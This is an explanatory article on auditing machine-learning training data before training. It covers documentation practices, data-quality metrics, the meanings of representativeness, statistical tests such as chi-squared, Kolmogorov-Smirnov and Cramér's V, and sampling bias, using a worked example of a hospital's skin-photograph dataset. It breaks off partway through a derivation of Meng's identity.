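# Auditing training data before a model is trained: representativeness, coverage, label errors and the cost of better data

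## What a data audit before training looks at

A data audit is a systematic check of a dataset's origin, make-up and labels against the use its owners intend. In machine learning, a program fits itself to examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. The fitted program is called a model, and the fitting is called training. Because a model takes its behaviour from its examples, faults in the examples tend to end up in the model.

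Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Hub*, a library of data-quality measures for medicine, object to the common practice of judging data by how well the trained model performs. They argue that performance also depends on the model's design and training settings, and that a high score means little if the test cases differ from the patients the model will be used on. DataEval's *Data Integrity*, the documentation of a software library for checking image datasets, makes the simpler argument that finding a fault before training takes a data review, while finding it afterwards also wastes a training run.

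### The vocabulary, and an example

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, documents or rows of a table. Each example often has a label, which is the answer the model learns to reproduce.

Suppose a hospital group wants a model that will help family doctors anywhere in the country decide which patients to send to a specialist. It has 10,000 photographs of skin, each labelled with a diagnosis. Three city clinics took them during ordinary appointments.

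The target population is everyone or everything the finished model will have to handle. Here that means every patient in the country whose skin a family doctor might photograph. This group differs from the country's inhabitants, and even more from the clinics' patients. A subgroup is a part of the data that shares one or more attributes, such as women over 75.

Before training, the group splits the photographs, say into 8,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The group doesn't train the model on the test examples, so the model's error on them estimates its error on new cases. Many teams also hold back a third portion, the validation set, for choosing between versions of a model. If all 10,000 photographs come from the same three clinics, though, the estimate holds only for new patients of those clinics.

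Large language models and image generators train in stages that use different data. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, describe pretraining as training on massive unlabelled or weakly labelled datasets, often from the internet, which gives the model general-purpose abilities. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller datasets for a specific task, and may also collect human judgements of its answers to steer it further. An auditor can check at least part of a fine-tuning set by hand, but a pretraining set is too large for anyone to read in full. The hospital group may well start from an image model that another organisation pretrained. Its 10,000 photographs would then be fine-tuning data, and the model would also depend on a pretraining set that the group probably cannot inspect.

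### The audit, step by step

Auditors usually state the intended use first, then trace the data's origin, profile the data, compare it with the target population, check the labels and decide what to do with the data. BSI's *Artificial intelligence. Data quality for analytics and machine learning*, its version of the international standard on the subject, covers much the same steps, from acquiring and preparing data through labelling to evaluation and use.

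The statement of use comes first because all the other steps refer back to it. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) includes a template for such a statement, with fields for the intended uses, uses to avoid and why, the people whose needs the writers consulted, and two or three mock examples of what the data should look like. The mock examples are useful because someone at the hospital group who mocks up a typical photograph from a village surgery, taken on a phone in poor light, will notice that it looks nothing like the clinics' pictures.

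Tracing the data's origin means finding out which patients came to the clinics and in which years, what cameras were used, who wrote each diagnosis and on what evidence, and what the patients agreed to. Almost none of this is in the image files. If the clinics photographed only lesions that a specialist found suspicious, the dataset would lack the ordinary harmless moles that family doctors see every day, and counting what is in the dataset would not reveal the gap.

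Profiling means counting the examples of each kind, the missing values, the impossible values and the duplicates. When Becker and colleagues profiled PTB-XL, a public set of 21,837 heart recordings, the patients' ages spanned 298 years because the dataset's makers had recorded every age over 99 as 300 for data protection. A standard outlier test divides a value's distance from the mean by the standard deviation and flags anything above 3. With a mean age of 62.77 and a standard deviation of 32.31, the entry 300 scores 7.3. The test doesn't show why a value is extreme. DataEval warns that an extreme image may be a broken sensor frame or a rare case that the model badly needs.

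Duplicates take more effort, because copies are seldom exact. DataEval has three methods:

- An exact hash is a short fingerprint of a file's bytes, and it finds only identical copies.
- A perceptual hash encodes an image's coarse pattern, so a recompressed or slightly cropped copy gets nearly the same fingerprint.
- Clustering compares embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a trained network represents images. It can match two separate photographs of one mole from different angles, which both kinds of hash miss, provided that the network represents skin well.

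Duplicates do the most harm when one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set. Suppose 600 of the hospital group's 2,000 test photographs have a near-copy among the training photographs, and the model gets all 600 right from memory. If it gets 80% of the other 1,400 right, its test accuracy is 86%, six points higher than its accuracy on new patients is likely to be. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) reports a mild real case. HAM10000, a public collection of skin images, contains near-identical pairs that are recorded as different lesions but may show the same lesion on two dates. In DermaMNIST, a benchmark that draws on the collection, seven such pairs had one image in the training set and the other in the test or validation set. The corrected version keeps both images of each pair in the training set. Seven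 pairs would barely change a score, but the risk is greater for a hospital because patients return, sometimes to a different clinic.

The auditor next compares the dataset's shares by age, sex, skin tone and region with national figures for the target population, and statistical tests can measure how far they differ. This works only for attributes that the clinics recorded. To estimate how many labels are wrong, specialists can diagnose a random sample again without seeing the original answers.

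Then somebody has to decide whether to use the dataset, repair it or drop it. Repair might mean removing duplicates, correcting labels or collecting photographs from rural practices. The group could also leave the data alone and limit the use to the three cities. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute advises teams to weigh quality against cost and to accept that errors will occur, with particular care where the stakes are high. DataEval recommends repeating the audit after any merger of datasets and whenever test results look too good.

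### Written records

An auditor who examines a dataset long after it was collected needs notes on how it was made. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) propose a format for these notes, modelled on the sheets of operating characteristics and test results that come with electronic components. It consists of questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They recommend that creators read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. The questions include whether the dataset is a sample of something larger and, if so, how anyone verified that the sample is representative, and whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the data.

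Gebru and colleagues refined the questions for about a year, partly with product teams at two large technology companies. They reworded the questions to discourage yes/no answers. They also moved the legal and ethical questions from a separate section into the other stages, because teams tended to skip them when they were grouped together.

They acknowledge that datasheets take time, may expose an organisation to legal risk, and are "not intended to serve as verification or proof of a dataset's composition". A datasheet records what a dataset's creators say about it, so an audit still has to check it against the data.

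Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) developed a shorter, more uniform record at Google, described in *Data Cards*, by working with 12 teams on 22 cards over two years. Their template covers 31 aspects of a dataset and concentrates on what nobody can infer from the data, such as the reasons behind a choice. Readers told them that it was as important to record what was unknown as what was known, because a blank field might mean that the information is secret, that nobody has it, or that the question does not apply. Writing a card also led some teams to re-examine their data, for instance to consider why so many values were unknown.

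*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) checked 602 papers that introduce datasets, mostly popular ones, against the 30 fields of Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made Croissant files compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026. On average the papers covered 19.2 fields. Nearly all gave a name, a description and a creator, and over 90% discussed limitations, but fewer than a quarter covered missing data or the dates of collection, which an auditor wants to know about early. The figures are approximate because a language model filled in 500 of the 602 records without human review, and they leave out anything that appears only on a dataset's web page.

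Datasets are documented less thoroughly outside research papers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that of 554,300 datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face, 12.9% list a task and 10.2% list a language. The language figure makes the gap look larger than it is, because some datasets, such as sets of photographs, have no language to list, but the low share that list a task is hard to excuse.

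Automation could fill many of these gaps, and Arda and colleagues offer a tool that drafts records for people to correct. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they saw reflection as the main purpose of writing one. Each position seems reasonable for some fields of a record. A program can copy a licence, but the systems that Arda and colleagues tested did worst on the long answers about how people collected and processed the data.

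### A general checklist, tried on two datasets

A datasheet is prose, and organisations that compare many datasets would like numbers. ETSI's *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), also known as TR 104 180, comes from one of the three standards bodies that the European Union officially recognises. It defines 18 metrics, most of them with a formula. In its press release ETSI sorts them into four groups:

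- fundamental quality: completeness, accuracy, reliability, consistency, precision, integrity, redundancy and uniqueness
- usability: availability, coverage, lineage, traceability and timeliness
- fairness: label quality, measurement bias and representation bias
- privacy and responsible use: anonymity and confidentiality

Most of the formulas are simple proportions. Completeness, for example, is the number of values present divided by the number expected.

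The project team tried the metrics on two public datasets. One is a NASA simulation of 100 aircraft engines wearing out, with 20,631 rows of sensor readings. The other is the Adult dataset, 32,561 training records from the 1994 US census, which researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Metric | Dataset | Score | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Engines | 100% | 192 readings from one sensor on one engine, all within three standard deviations of their own mean |
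| Timeliness | Engines | 99.4% | Delays on an invented network |
| Completeness | Census | 99.1% | Share of all cells with a value |
| Coverage | Census | 100% | Presence of all five race categories |
| Label quality | Census | 100% | 153 records with capital gains above $50,000, all labelled as high earners |
| Representation bias | Census | 0.36 | Women's rate of high income divided by men's |

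The accuracy test would pass a sensor that consistently read several degrees too high, because the standard comes from the readings themselves. The timeliness score follows from the team's assumptions. The team drew delays from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 20, and set the limit at 100. That limit is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so about six arrivals in a thousand should be late, and the team got six. The 99.1% completeness score is an average over 14 columns, and in two of them, type of employer and occupation, 5.6% of the values are missing. One person in each race category would have been enough for full coverage. The label check covered fewer than one record in 200.

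The representation bias score compares how often men and women in the dataset have high incomes. Some 30.6% of the men do and 10.9% of the women, a ratio of 0.36, which is far below the 0.8 that ETSI treats as a warning line. Despite its name, the score does not depend on how many women are in the dataset. Women make up 10,771 of the 32,561 people, about a third, and doubling their number at the same rate of high income would not change the score. The gap may even be an accurate record of American incomes in 1994. Whether it is a fault depends on how the data will be used. A historian of wages needs the gap in the data, but it is a problem for a bank that trains a lending model on it.

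Caveats like this get lost quickly. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, a news report on the metrics, wrote that the engine data "held up well" but did not mention that it was simulated. ETSI itself concludes that quality depends on the intended use, and notes that measuring the census data's true accuracy would require something like tax records to check against.

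### A checklist for medicine

Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) developed the METRIC framework for medical training data, which now has 26 dimensions in five clusters: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. The framework lists what to check but doesn't specify how to measure it. Metric Hub provides 60 metrics for the 14 dimensions that can be quantified. Each metric has a card covering its definition, prerequisites and pitfalls, and each of these dimensions has a decision tree for choosing among its metrics.

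The main difference from ETSI's list is the trees, which can end without a good answer. The tree for accuracy starts with whether a ground truth exists. The heart recordings in PTB-XL have neither a ground truth nor blank-sample measurements, so the tree leads to entropy, a measure of irregularity in the signal that Becker and colleagues accept as a rough stand-in for noise. Most recordings had a single annotator, which left no second annotation to compare, so they report no figure for wrong labels. That is more honest than reporting 100% based on 153 records.

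They also tested whether the metrics respond to damaged data. They drew a subset of 4,000 men and 1,000 women from PTB-XL and computed the Hill number, the effective number of groups. Their result matches one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which gives 2.00 for two equal groups and 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47 for this subset. So the metric detects imbalance, but it doesn't show whether balance is desirable.

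### Why a score needs a stated use

Suppose the hospital group's photographs come in equal numbers from its three clinics. The Hill number for "clinic" is then 3.00, the best possible value for three clinics, even though all three are in cities. ETSI's coverage formula has the same problem but makes it more visible, because it divides the number of categories present by the number in a target that someone has to supply. For a tool that will serve the three clinics, coverage is three out of three, or 100%. For a national tool in a country with, say, 20 health regions, it is three out of 20, or 15%. The photographs are the same in both cases, so they can't determine on their own which figure applies.

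Some faults, such as a file that will not open, matter for any use, and Becker and colleagues distinguish the intrinsic quality of data from its fitness for a task. Fewer faults are intrinsic than one might expect, though. In PTB-XL, the descriptive information about patients and devices is only 37% complete, but that figure averages over 26 varied fields, many of which a given project may never need. Similarly, the ages recorded as 300 do not affect a model that never uses age.

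Scores are more useful for comparison, for instance between two versions of one dataset, or before and after a repair. Becker and colleagues set no thresholds separating good scores from bad, and they doubt that fixed ones could hold across uses, because the same fault probably does different amounts of damage in different systems. They leave open how severe a given fault must be before it starts to harm a given kind of model.

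## What it means for a dataset to be representative, and how that is tested

"Representative" has several meanings, and a dataset can fit one of them while failing another. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued them in four papers in 1979 and 1980, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, applied the catalogue to training data. Four of the meanings matter most here:

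- A miniature of the population has the same proportions as the whole. If 30% of the hospital group's target patients are over 65, so are 3,000 of its 10,000 photographs.
- Typical cases stand for their kind, as a textbook picture of a melanoma does.
- A spread of cases, or coverage, includes some of every kind, however rare.
- An unsupported claim uses the word to recommend the data, with no grounds given.

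Kruskal and Mosteller also found that some writers called a sample "representative" when the method of selection favoured no members of the population over others. They thought anyone who calls a sample representative should also describe how they drew it.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 140 papers that introduced datasets at two leading conferences in 2021. Of the 140, 93 described the data as covering a range of cases, 25 as a miniature of the population and 18 as typical, and some papers used more than one of these meanings. Twelve called the data representative without supporting the claim. One paper described its set of time-related questions, drawn from Wikipedia, as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

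Dataset makers therefore most often use "representative" to mean coverage, although many readers will assume it means a miniature of the population. If the hospital group collected 2,000 photographs of each of five skin tones, its dataset would cover skin tone well, but in nearly every country it would be a poor miniature, because the five tones are not equally common.

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace how calling data "representative" came to give it an authority it may not deserve. One case is *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd. The Lynds wanted a town "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They chose one with few Black or foreign-born residents, admitted that this was unusual for an industrial city, and left Black schoolchildren's answers out of a published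 table of opinions. Newspapers still treated the book as a portrait of the nation. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word is rarely enough on its own. A claim that a dataset is representative is empty unless someone specifies the respects in which the dataset resembles the population.

### Random selection or balanced contents

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether a sample is representative because of how it was selected or because of what it contains. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) traces the dispute from Anders Kiær, the Norwegian who promoted sampling in the 1890s and wanted samples to meet both criteria, to Jerzy Neyman, whose 1934 paper persuaded most of the field to prefer random selection.

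Random selection is especially useful because it also works for attributes that nobody recorded. The hospital group can compare its patients' ages with national figures, but it probably has no record of how much sun they have had. A random sample would match the population's sun exposure too, on average, though any single sample can be off by chance. A large American survey of mental illness had 47.5% men when the population had 49.1%, so its researchers gave the men's answers extra weight.

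Zhao prefers to judge a sample by its balance on the relevant features, because truly random samples are hard to get in the social sciences. This requires choosing which features are relevant. The American survey adjusted for seven characteristics, a similar German one for four and an Australian one for none, and Zhao found little explanation for the choices.

*On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) applies the selection view to model training. It defines training as representative when the model's expected prediction for any unit outside the training set doesn't depend on whether that unit's answer is known. Error on the held-back examples is then an estimate of error on everyone else. The definition depends on the sampling plan, so a dataset with the right proportions but no known plan doesn't meet it. The hospital group has no such plan, because its patients came to the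 clinics for their own reasons, so it has to compare contents instead.

### The argument that training data should mirror the population

The case for a miniature goes like this:

1. Training looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training examples.
2. If those examples are a large random draw from the cases the model will meet, and the model hasn't merely memorised them, its average error in use will be about as low.
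3. The owners want the lowest average error in use.
4. So they should train on data that mirrors the target population.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested this on US census data from 2018. They used linear regression to predict the logarithm of income for 195,665 working Californians from attributes such as age, education and hours worked. They trained one model on all 156,532 training records and others on samples a fifth that size, selected in different ways. The miniature sample matched the proportions of 54 groups defined by age, sex and race. A "density" sample favoured people with few close neighbours in the data, which gives coverage.

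The miniature was a fifth the size of the full data but had nearly the same average squared error (0.7915 against 0.7912). The density sample's error was 0.8321, about 5% higher than the miniature's. These results support the mirror argument for average error within the same population.

The argument depends heavily on the word "average" and on the model having to compromise between different kinds of case. If the right diagnosis for a given photograph is the same wherever the patient lives, the best prediction for that photograph doesn't depend on how common such photographs are. A flexible model with plenty of examples of every kind could then learn it from data in almost any proportions. Proportions matter when the model is too simple, or the data too thin, to fit every kind of case, because training then favours the common ones. Linear regression is a simple model, so the census experiment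 may exaggerate how much a large neural network would lose.

Matching a dataset to real use is easier to defend for the test set, which is meant to estimate average error in that use. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, discusses requiring representativeness only for the test set, but the group could not agree. Opponents worried that a weak training set would go unnoticed until late, when it costs more to fix, and that dropping the requirement for training data would remove a layer of checking.

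### Objections, and what can be said in reply

Delseny and colleagues hold that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. This is harder still for photographs and text, which have no natural list of attributes to compare. Delseny and colleagues regard mammograms as one of the more workable cases because the images all show the same part of the body under controlled conditions, and most of the variation comes from factors one can list, such as age and genetics. For pictures of open street scenes, they think trying to demonstrate representativeness is futile unless the designers severely restrict where the system may operate.

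Developers can write down the population that a dataset is meant to represent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a structured list of the conditions in which a system will work, with probabilities attached, so that developers can compare the training data with it. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the sources for such probabilities, with real-world data first, followed by a trusted simulation, a physical assumption and expert judgement. If none is available, developers flag the attribute as undefined. Writing the assumptions down lets critics examine them, but doesn't make them true. A mismatch is easier to establish than a match. For example, a hospital group can know that its data include no rural patients without knowing the full makeup of the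 national population.

The population may also change. Chasalow and Levy cite the statistician David Hand, who thought the assumption that future data will match the training data was "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". In the census experiment, coverage worked better under such a change. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied their Californian models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the density model beat the miniature in 41 of the 50 places, with an average improvement of 4%. This is a reason to prefer a miniature for a model that will be used only in one stable place, but to accept some loss of accuracy there if the model will also be used elsewhere.

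A miniature that matches the population's proportions contains few examples of small groups. Native Americans made up 0.9% of the Californian data, which is about 280 people in a miniature of 31,306. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured the difference in predictions between White and Native American people, after accounting for their true incomes. The density sample reduced this difference from 0.0017 to 0.0010.

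Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, make the same objection about skin images. HAM10000 has roughly 20 images of lighter skin for each one of darker skin, close to the 22:1 they cite for the source population, though that figure seems to come from melanoma rates rather than the mix of patients. They trained five kinds of network on the collection and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá. When one of the networks flagged a lesion as malignant, it was right 89.7% of the time in lighter skin and 48.4% of the time in darker skin.

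That gap probably overstates the difference in the network's skill. The network caught 78.9% of the malignant lesions in darker skin, and the two percentages for that group fit only one split of its 58 images: 19 malignant lesions, with the network flagging 15 of them and 16 harmless ones. By the same reasoning, at least 79 of the 107 lighter-skin images were malignant. A flag is more often right in a group where most lesions are cancers, even if the network is equally good in both groups. The share of cancers caught is a fairer comparison. It was 88.6% in lighter skin and 78.9% in darker skin, a difference that Morales-Forero and colleagues report was not statistically significant. The result is consistent with the objection but supports it only weakly.

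A dataset can mirror the population even if some groups are sampled at a higher rate than others. Survey researchers often sample a small group more heavily and then weight it back down. If a group makes up 5% of the population and 20% of the sample, each of its records gets a weight of a quarter. The weighted data still mirror the population, and the group's error rate is estimated from four times as many cases as in a proportional sample of the same size. But the weights also push training back towards the majority, so a team that cares about the group's accuracy for its own sake may prefer to train without them.

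A dataset that accurately reflects a population also reproduces the effects of past injustice. Chasalow and Levy describe American life insurers in the 1880s, who charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit, citing mortality figures from the 1870 census and elsewhere. Campaigners replied that the figures came from a population just out of slavery and might not hold in future. They also argued that Black customers had a right to equal treatment even if the figures were accurate.

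The campaigners first dispute that the data match the population, and data that match it more closely could answer that objection. No test of a dataset is relevant to their appeal to rights. Some dataset makers respond by choosing a target population that differs from the real one. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention a set of synthetic biographies whose makers balanced gender and nationality. This choice is legitimate if the makers state it, and auditors can then test the data against the stated target.

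### Five tests of a match

Suppose 30% of the hospital group's target patients are under 40, 40% are 40 to 64, and 30% are 65 or over. In the photographs, the shares for the same age groups are 33%, 40% and 27%. Each test below compares these two sets of shares.

The chi-squared test compares the count in each band with the count expected from the population:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

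With 10,000 photographs, the expected counts are 3,000, 4,000 and 3,000, and the observed counts are 3,300, 4,000 and 2,700. So χ² = 300²/3,000 + 0 + 300²/3,000 = 60. With three bands, a random sample from the population would give a χ² above 5.99 only 5% of the time, so the dataset fails the test. With 200 photographs in the same proportions, the expected counts are 60, 80 and 60, the observed counts are 66, 80 and 54, and χ² is 1.2, so the dataset passes. At these proportions, a dataset fails once it has more than about 1,000 photographs.

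The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits values with an order, such as age in years. It takes the share of the data at or below each value x, written F(x), and finds the largest gap:

D = max |F_sample(x) − F_population(x)|

In the example, 33% of the sample is under 40 against 30% of the population, and 73% is under 65 against 70%, so D is 0.03. The 5% limit is about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of records. This gives 0.014 for 10,000 records and 0.096 for 200. (With ages grouped into bands the limit is too lenient, so the exact ages are better.)

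*KuaiRec* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) is an example of how easily people misread a pass. Its dataset comes from a Chinese video app and covers 1,411 users who had each seen almost all of 3,327 videos. The researchers chose the users and videos so that as many of the user-video pairs as possible were already on record. They then used Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to compare six user features and six video features with the whole platform. All 12 passed at the 5% level, and they concluded that the data were representative. With 1,411 users, though, a feature passes if D is below about 0.036, so the three-point gap in the hospital example would pass too. Most of the user features, such as location and operating system, have no natural order, so D depends on the order in which the categories are listed. None of the six user features measures how much people watch, even though the selection favoured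 people who watch a lot.

The population stability index comes from lending, where banks use it to check whether new applicants still resemble those on whom they built a credit score. With s for a band's share of the sample and p for its share of the population:

PSI = Σ (s − p) × ln(s / p)

The example gives 0.03 × ln(1.1) + (−0.03) × ln(0.9) = 0.006. By convention, lenders treat values under 0.1 as little change and values over 0.25 as a major shift. The index depends only on the share of records in each band, so the same shares give the same value for 200 records as for 10,000. It cannot be calculated when a band is empty, because the logarithm is then undefined.

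Maximum mean discrepancy handles many attributes at once, including the embeddings of photographs. It needs a kernel, which is a function k that scores how similar two records are, and a set of records from the population itself:

MMD² = average k within the sample + average k within the population − 2 × average k between the two

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is zero if the two sets have the same distribution, because records then resemble each other as much across the sets as within them. For example, a crude kernel might score 1 for two people in the same age band and 0 otherwise. If the average scores are 0.3418 and 0.3400 within the two sets and 0.3400 across them, MMD² is 0.0018. To judge whether a value could be due to chance, the auditor pools the records, splits them at random many times and sees how often the result is at least as large. The choice of kernel matters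 a good deal. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that tests of this kind need a lot of computation for large datasets with many attributes, and even 10,000 records make about 50 million pairs.

The last test is to train a classifier to tell the sample from the population. The auditor mixes equal numbers of records from each, trains on half of the mixture and measures accuracy on the other half. Accuracy near 50% means that the classifier found no difference. In general, the best possible accuracy is

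½ + ¼ Σ |s − p|

which here is 51.5%. This method has the advantage that the auditor can look at which features the classifier used. It can also pick up differences that nobody cares about, such as the file format in which one clinic saves its images.

| Measure | 10,000 records | 200 records |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared (limit 5.99) | 60, rejected | 1.2, passed |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.03, rejected | 0.03, passed |
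| Population stability index | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, squared | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Classifier's best accuracy | 51.5%, three standard errors above chance | 51.5%, well within chance |
| Cramér's V | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The last two methods need records from the target population. The chi-squared test and the stability index need only the share of that population in each group, which a national statistics office can often supply.

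### Why auditors report the size of the difference

Cramér's V, in the last row, is an effect size, meaning a measure of how large a difference is, separate from whether it is statistically significant. For a comparison with fixed population shares it is

V = √(χ² / n)

and so √(60/10,000) and √(1.2/200) both give 0.077.

Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, needed it because their dataset was so large, with 1.97 million rows from simulated near-collisions between aircraft. The simulations were run to test neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid each other. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that such data follow the distribution intended for each operating condition. Its guidance lists the chi-squared and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests as suitable but sets no threshold for an acceptable mismatch.

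The team ran a chi-squared test on the time left until the two aircraft would be closest. These times should be spread almost evenly, because the simulator records at a fixed rate. The test rejected the match however they divided the range into bins. They concluded that with so many rows it would reject everything, and replaced it with two measures of how large the mismatch is, Cramér's V and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is Σ p × ln(p/s), where p is a bin's share of the target and s is its share of the data. It reacts strongly where the data lack cases that the target calls for. Adding the same sum with p and s exchanged gives the population stability index.

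The team drew up grades for each measure to relate the results to EASA's requirement. A V below 0.10 is "excellent", below 0.20 "good", below 0.30 "moderate", below 0.40 "poor", and anything higher a "fail". The team adapted these grades from conventions in psychology, and EASA has not adopted them. The hospital group's V of 0.077 would count as excellent.

The published scores don't seem to follow the formula above. The time variable got a V of 0.0013 over 100 bins, which for 1.97 million rows implies a χ² of about 3.3. But the test rejected this variable, and it only rejects above about 123. The scores do fit if the team also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, as a remark in their discussion suggests. Under the simple formula, the time variable would score about 0.013, which is still "excellent", but relative altitude, which they scored at 0.17 and graded "good", would score about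 1.7, far into "fail".

That changes one of their findings. Altitude also failed on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the team attributed the disagreement between the two measures to that divergence's sensitivity to empty bins. Under the simple formula, the measures agree. The altitude data are badly bunched, mostly within 500 feet of zero, while the target extends 2,800 feet either way, even though about 90% of the bins contain data. Some of the mismatch may come from the target itself, since the team assumed a broad bell curve and real encounters probably cluster at small altitude differences. Anyone who reports V should also give the formula and the number of bins.

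V can also be small when a small group is missing entirely. If a group makes up 1% of the population and the sample has none of it, V is √(0.01/0.99), or 0.10, on the border between "excellent" and "good". Stefani and colleagues therefore require at least one record in every bin before they consider V. One record is a very low minimum, and how many a small group needs is a separate question about coverage.

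### Matching every attribute and missing a combination

Most of these checks look at one attribute at a time, and a dataset can pass them all and still be wrong. Suppose that 70% of the target patients are under 60 and 80% have lighter skin, and that age and skin tone are unrelated. The hospital group's 10,000 photographs could look like this:

| Group | Expected | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60, lighter skin | 5,600 | 5,000 |
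| Under 60, darker skin | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 60 or over, lighter skin | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| 60 or over, darker skin | 600 | 0 |

Exactly 70% of the photographs show people under 60 and 80% show lighter skin, so χ² is zero for age and skin tone when each is tested separately. Yet no photograph shows an older patient with darker skin. Across the four combinations of age and skin tone, χ² is 1,071 and V is 0.33, which is "poor" on the aviation scale.

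A classifier trained to separate these photographs from the population could reach 56% accuracy, but only if it can use the two attributes jointly, as a decision tree can. A plain logistic regression, which adds up a separate effect for each attribute, would detect no difference, because neither attribute's distribution differs on its own.

The obvious remedy is to test combinations of attributes, but their number grows quickly. Ten attributes with four values each make over a million combinations, a hundred times the number of photographs. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe the same limit in an effort to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. ImageNet's researchers could balance only one attribute at a time, because the groups became too small when they tried race and gender together.

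A companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), checks which combinations of variables are missing from an aircraft dataset, again with 1.97 million rows. Four of the variables, cut into 100, 32, 32 and 60 bins, would make 6.1 million combinations, three times the number of rows. The team removes combinations that are physically impossible or pose no danger, such as aircraft far apart in altitude seconds before they pass each other. This shrinks the space by roughly 60%, and the method then lists every remaining combination that has no data.

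Aviation engineers can do this because they can use the laws of motion to rule out combinations. Doctors have only partial knowledge of this kind, so the hospital group would have to choose which combinations to check. Checking pairs of attributes is more manageable than checking full combinations. Ten attributes make 45 pairs, and if each attribute has four values, each pair has 16 cells. If 10,000 photographs were spread evenly, each cell would have 625, though rare pairings would have far fewer. A dermatologist could narrow the list to pairs that plausibly change how a lesion looks, such as skin tone with body site, or age with diagnosis. National figures for those pairs may not exist, and the group would then have to collect a small random sample of patients from family doctors for comparison.

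## Sampling bias and why a larger dataset does not cure it

A random sample of a few hundred patients from family doctors could be more useful for some questions than the hospital group's 10,000 photographs because of its selection mechanism, the process that determines which members of the target population end up in a dataset. In a simple random sample, everyone has the same chance of being included. Patients entered the clinics' data if they lived nearby, worried about a mole, kept the appointment and agreed to a photograph. Sampling bias is the distortion that arises when some cases are more likely to be included than others.

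Even a complete dataset can have sampling bias. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on the concept of algorithmic bias, uses criminal records as its example. A file of everyone convicted of a crime is a complete record of convictions but a poor record of who commits crimes, because police choose whom to stop and judges choose whose testimony to believe.

### Selection on recorded attributes and on the outcome

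Suppose the hospital group wants to know what share of the lesions that family doctors photograph will be cancers. In the target population, 70% of patients are under 60, and 2% of their lesions are cancers. The other 30% are 60 or over, and 10% of their lesions are cancers. The true share is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%.

Suppose the clinics attract older people, so only 40% of the photographs show patients under 60, and that age alone affects who is included. The share of cancers in the data is then 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%. The group can correct this with survey weights, which are 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for the younger patients and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for the older ones. The weighted share is 4.4%.

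Now suppose patients come because a lesion worries them, so in each age group a cancer is three times as likely as a harmless lesion to reach the clinics. Cancers then make up 5.8% of the younger patients' photographs and 25% of the older patients'. Weighting by age gives 0.7 × 5.8% + 0.3 × 25% = 11.5%, more than two and a half times the true rate. The group couldn't detect the factor of three from its photographs, because a population with cancer rates of 5.8% and 25% and no such selection would produce the same data. It would need an outside figure, such as a cancer registry's count or the small random sample.

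Statisticians call selection ignorable if it depends only on recorded attributes, and non-ignorable if it still depends on the outcome after accounting for those attributes. An unrecorded attribute can make selection non-ignorable if it affects both who is selected and the outcome. For example, if people with heavy sun exposure visit the clinics more often and also have more cancers, weighting by age does not remove that bias.

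### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how large the error from any selection mechanism is. Give every member of the population a number R, which is 1 for those in the dataset and 0 for the rest, and let G be the outcome of interest. The average of R over the whole population is f, the share of the population in the dataset. The dataset's average of G is avg(R × G) / f, with this average also taken over the whole population, so

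error = avg(R × G) / f − avg(G) = [avg(R × G) − f × avg(G)] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R is always 0 or 1. Writing σ for the standard deviation of G and dividing by f gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

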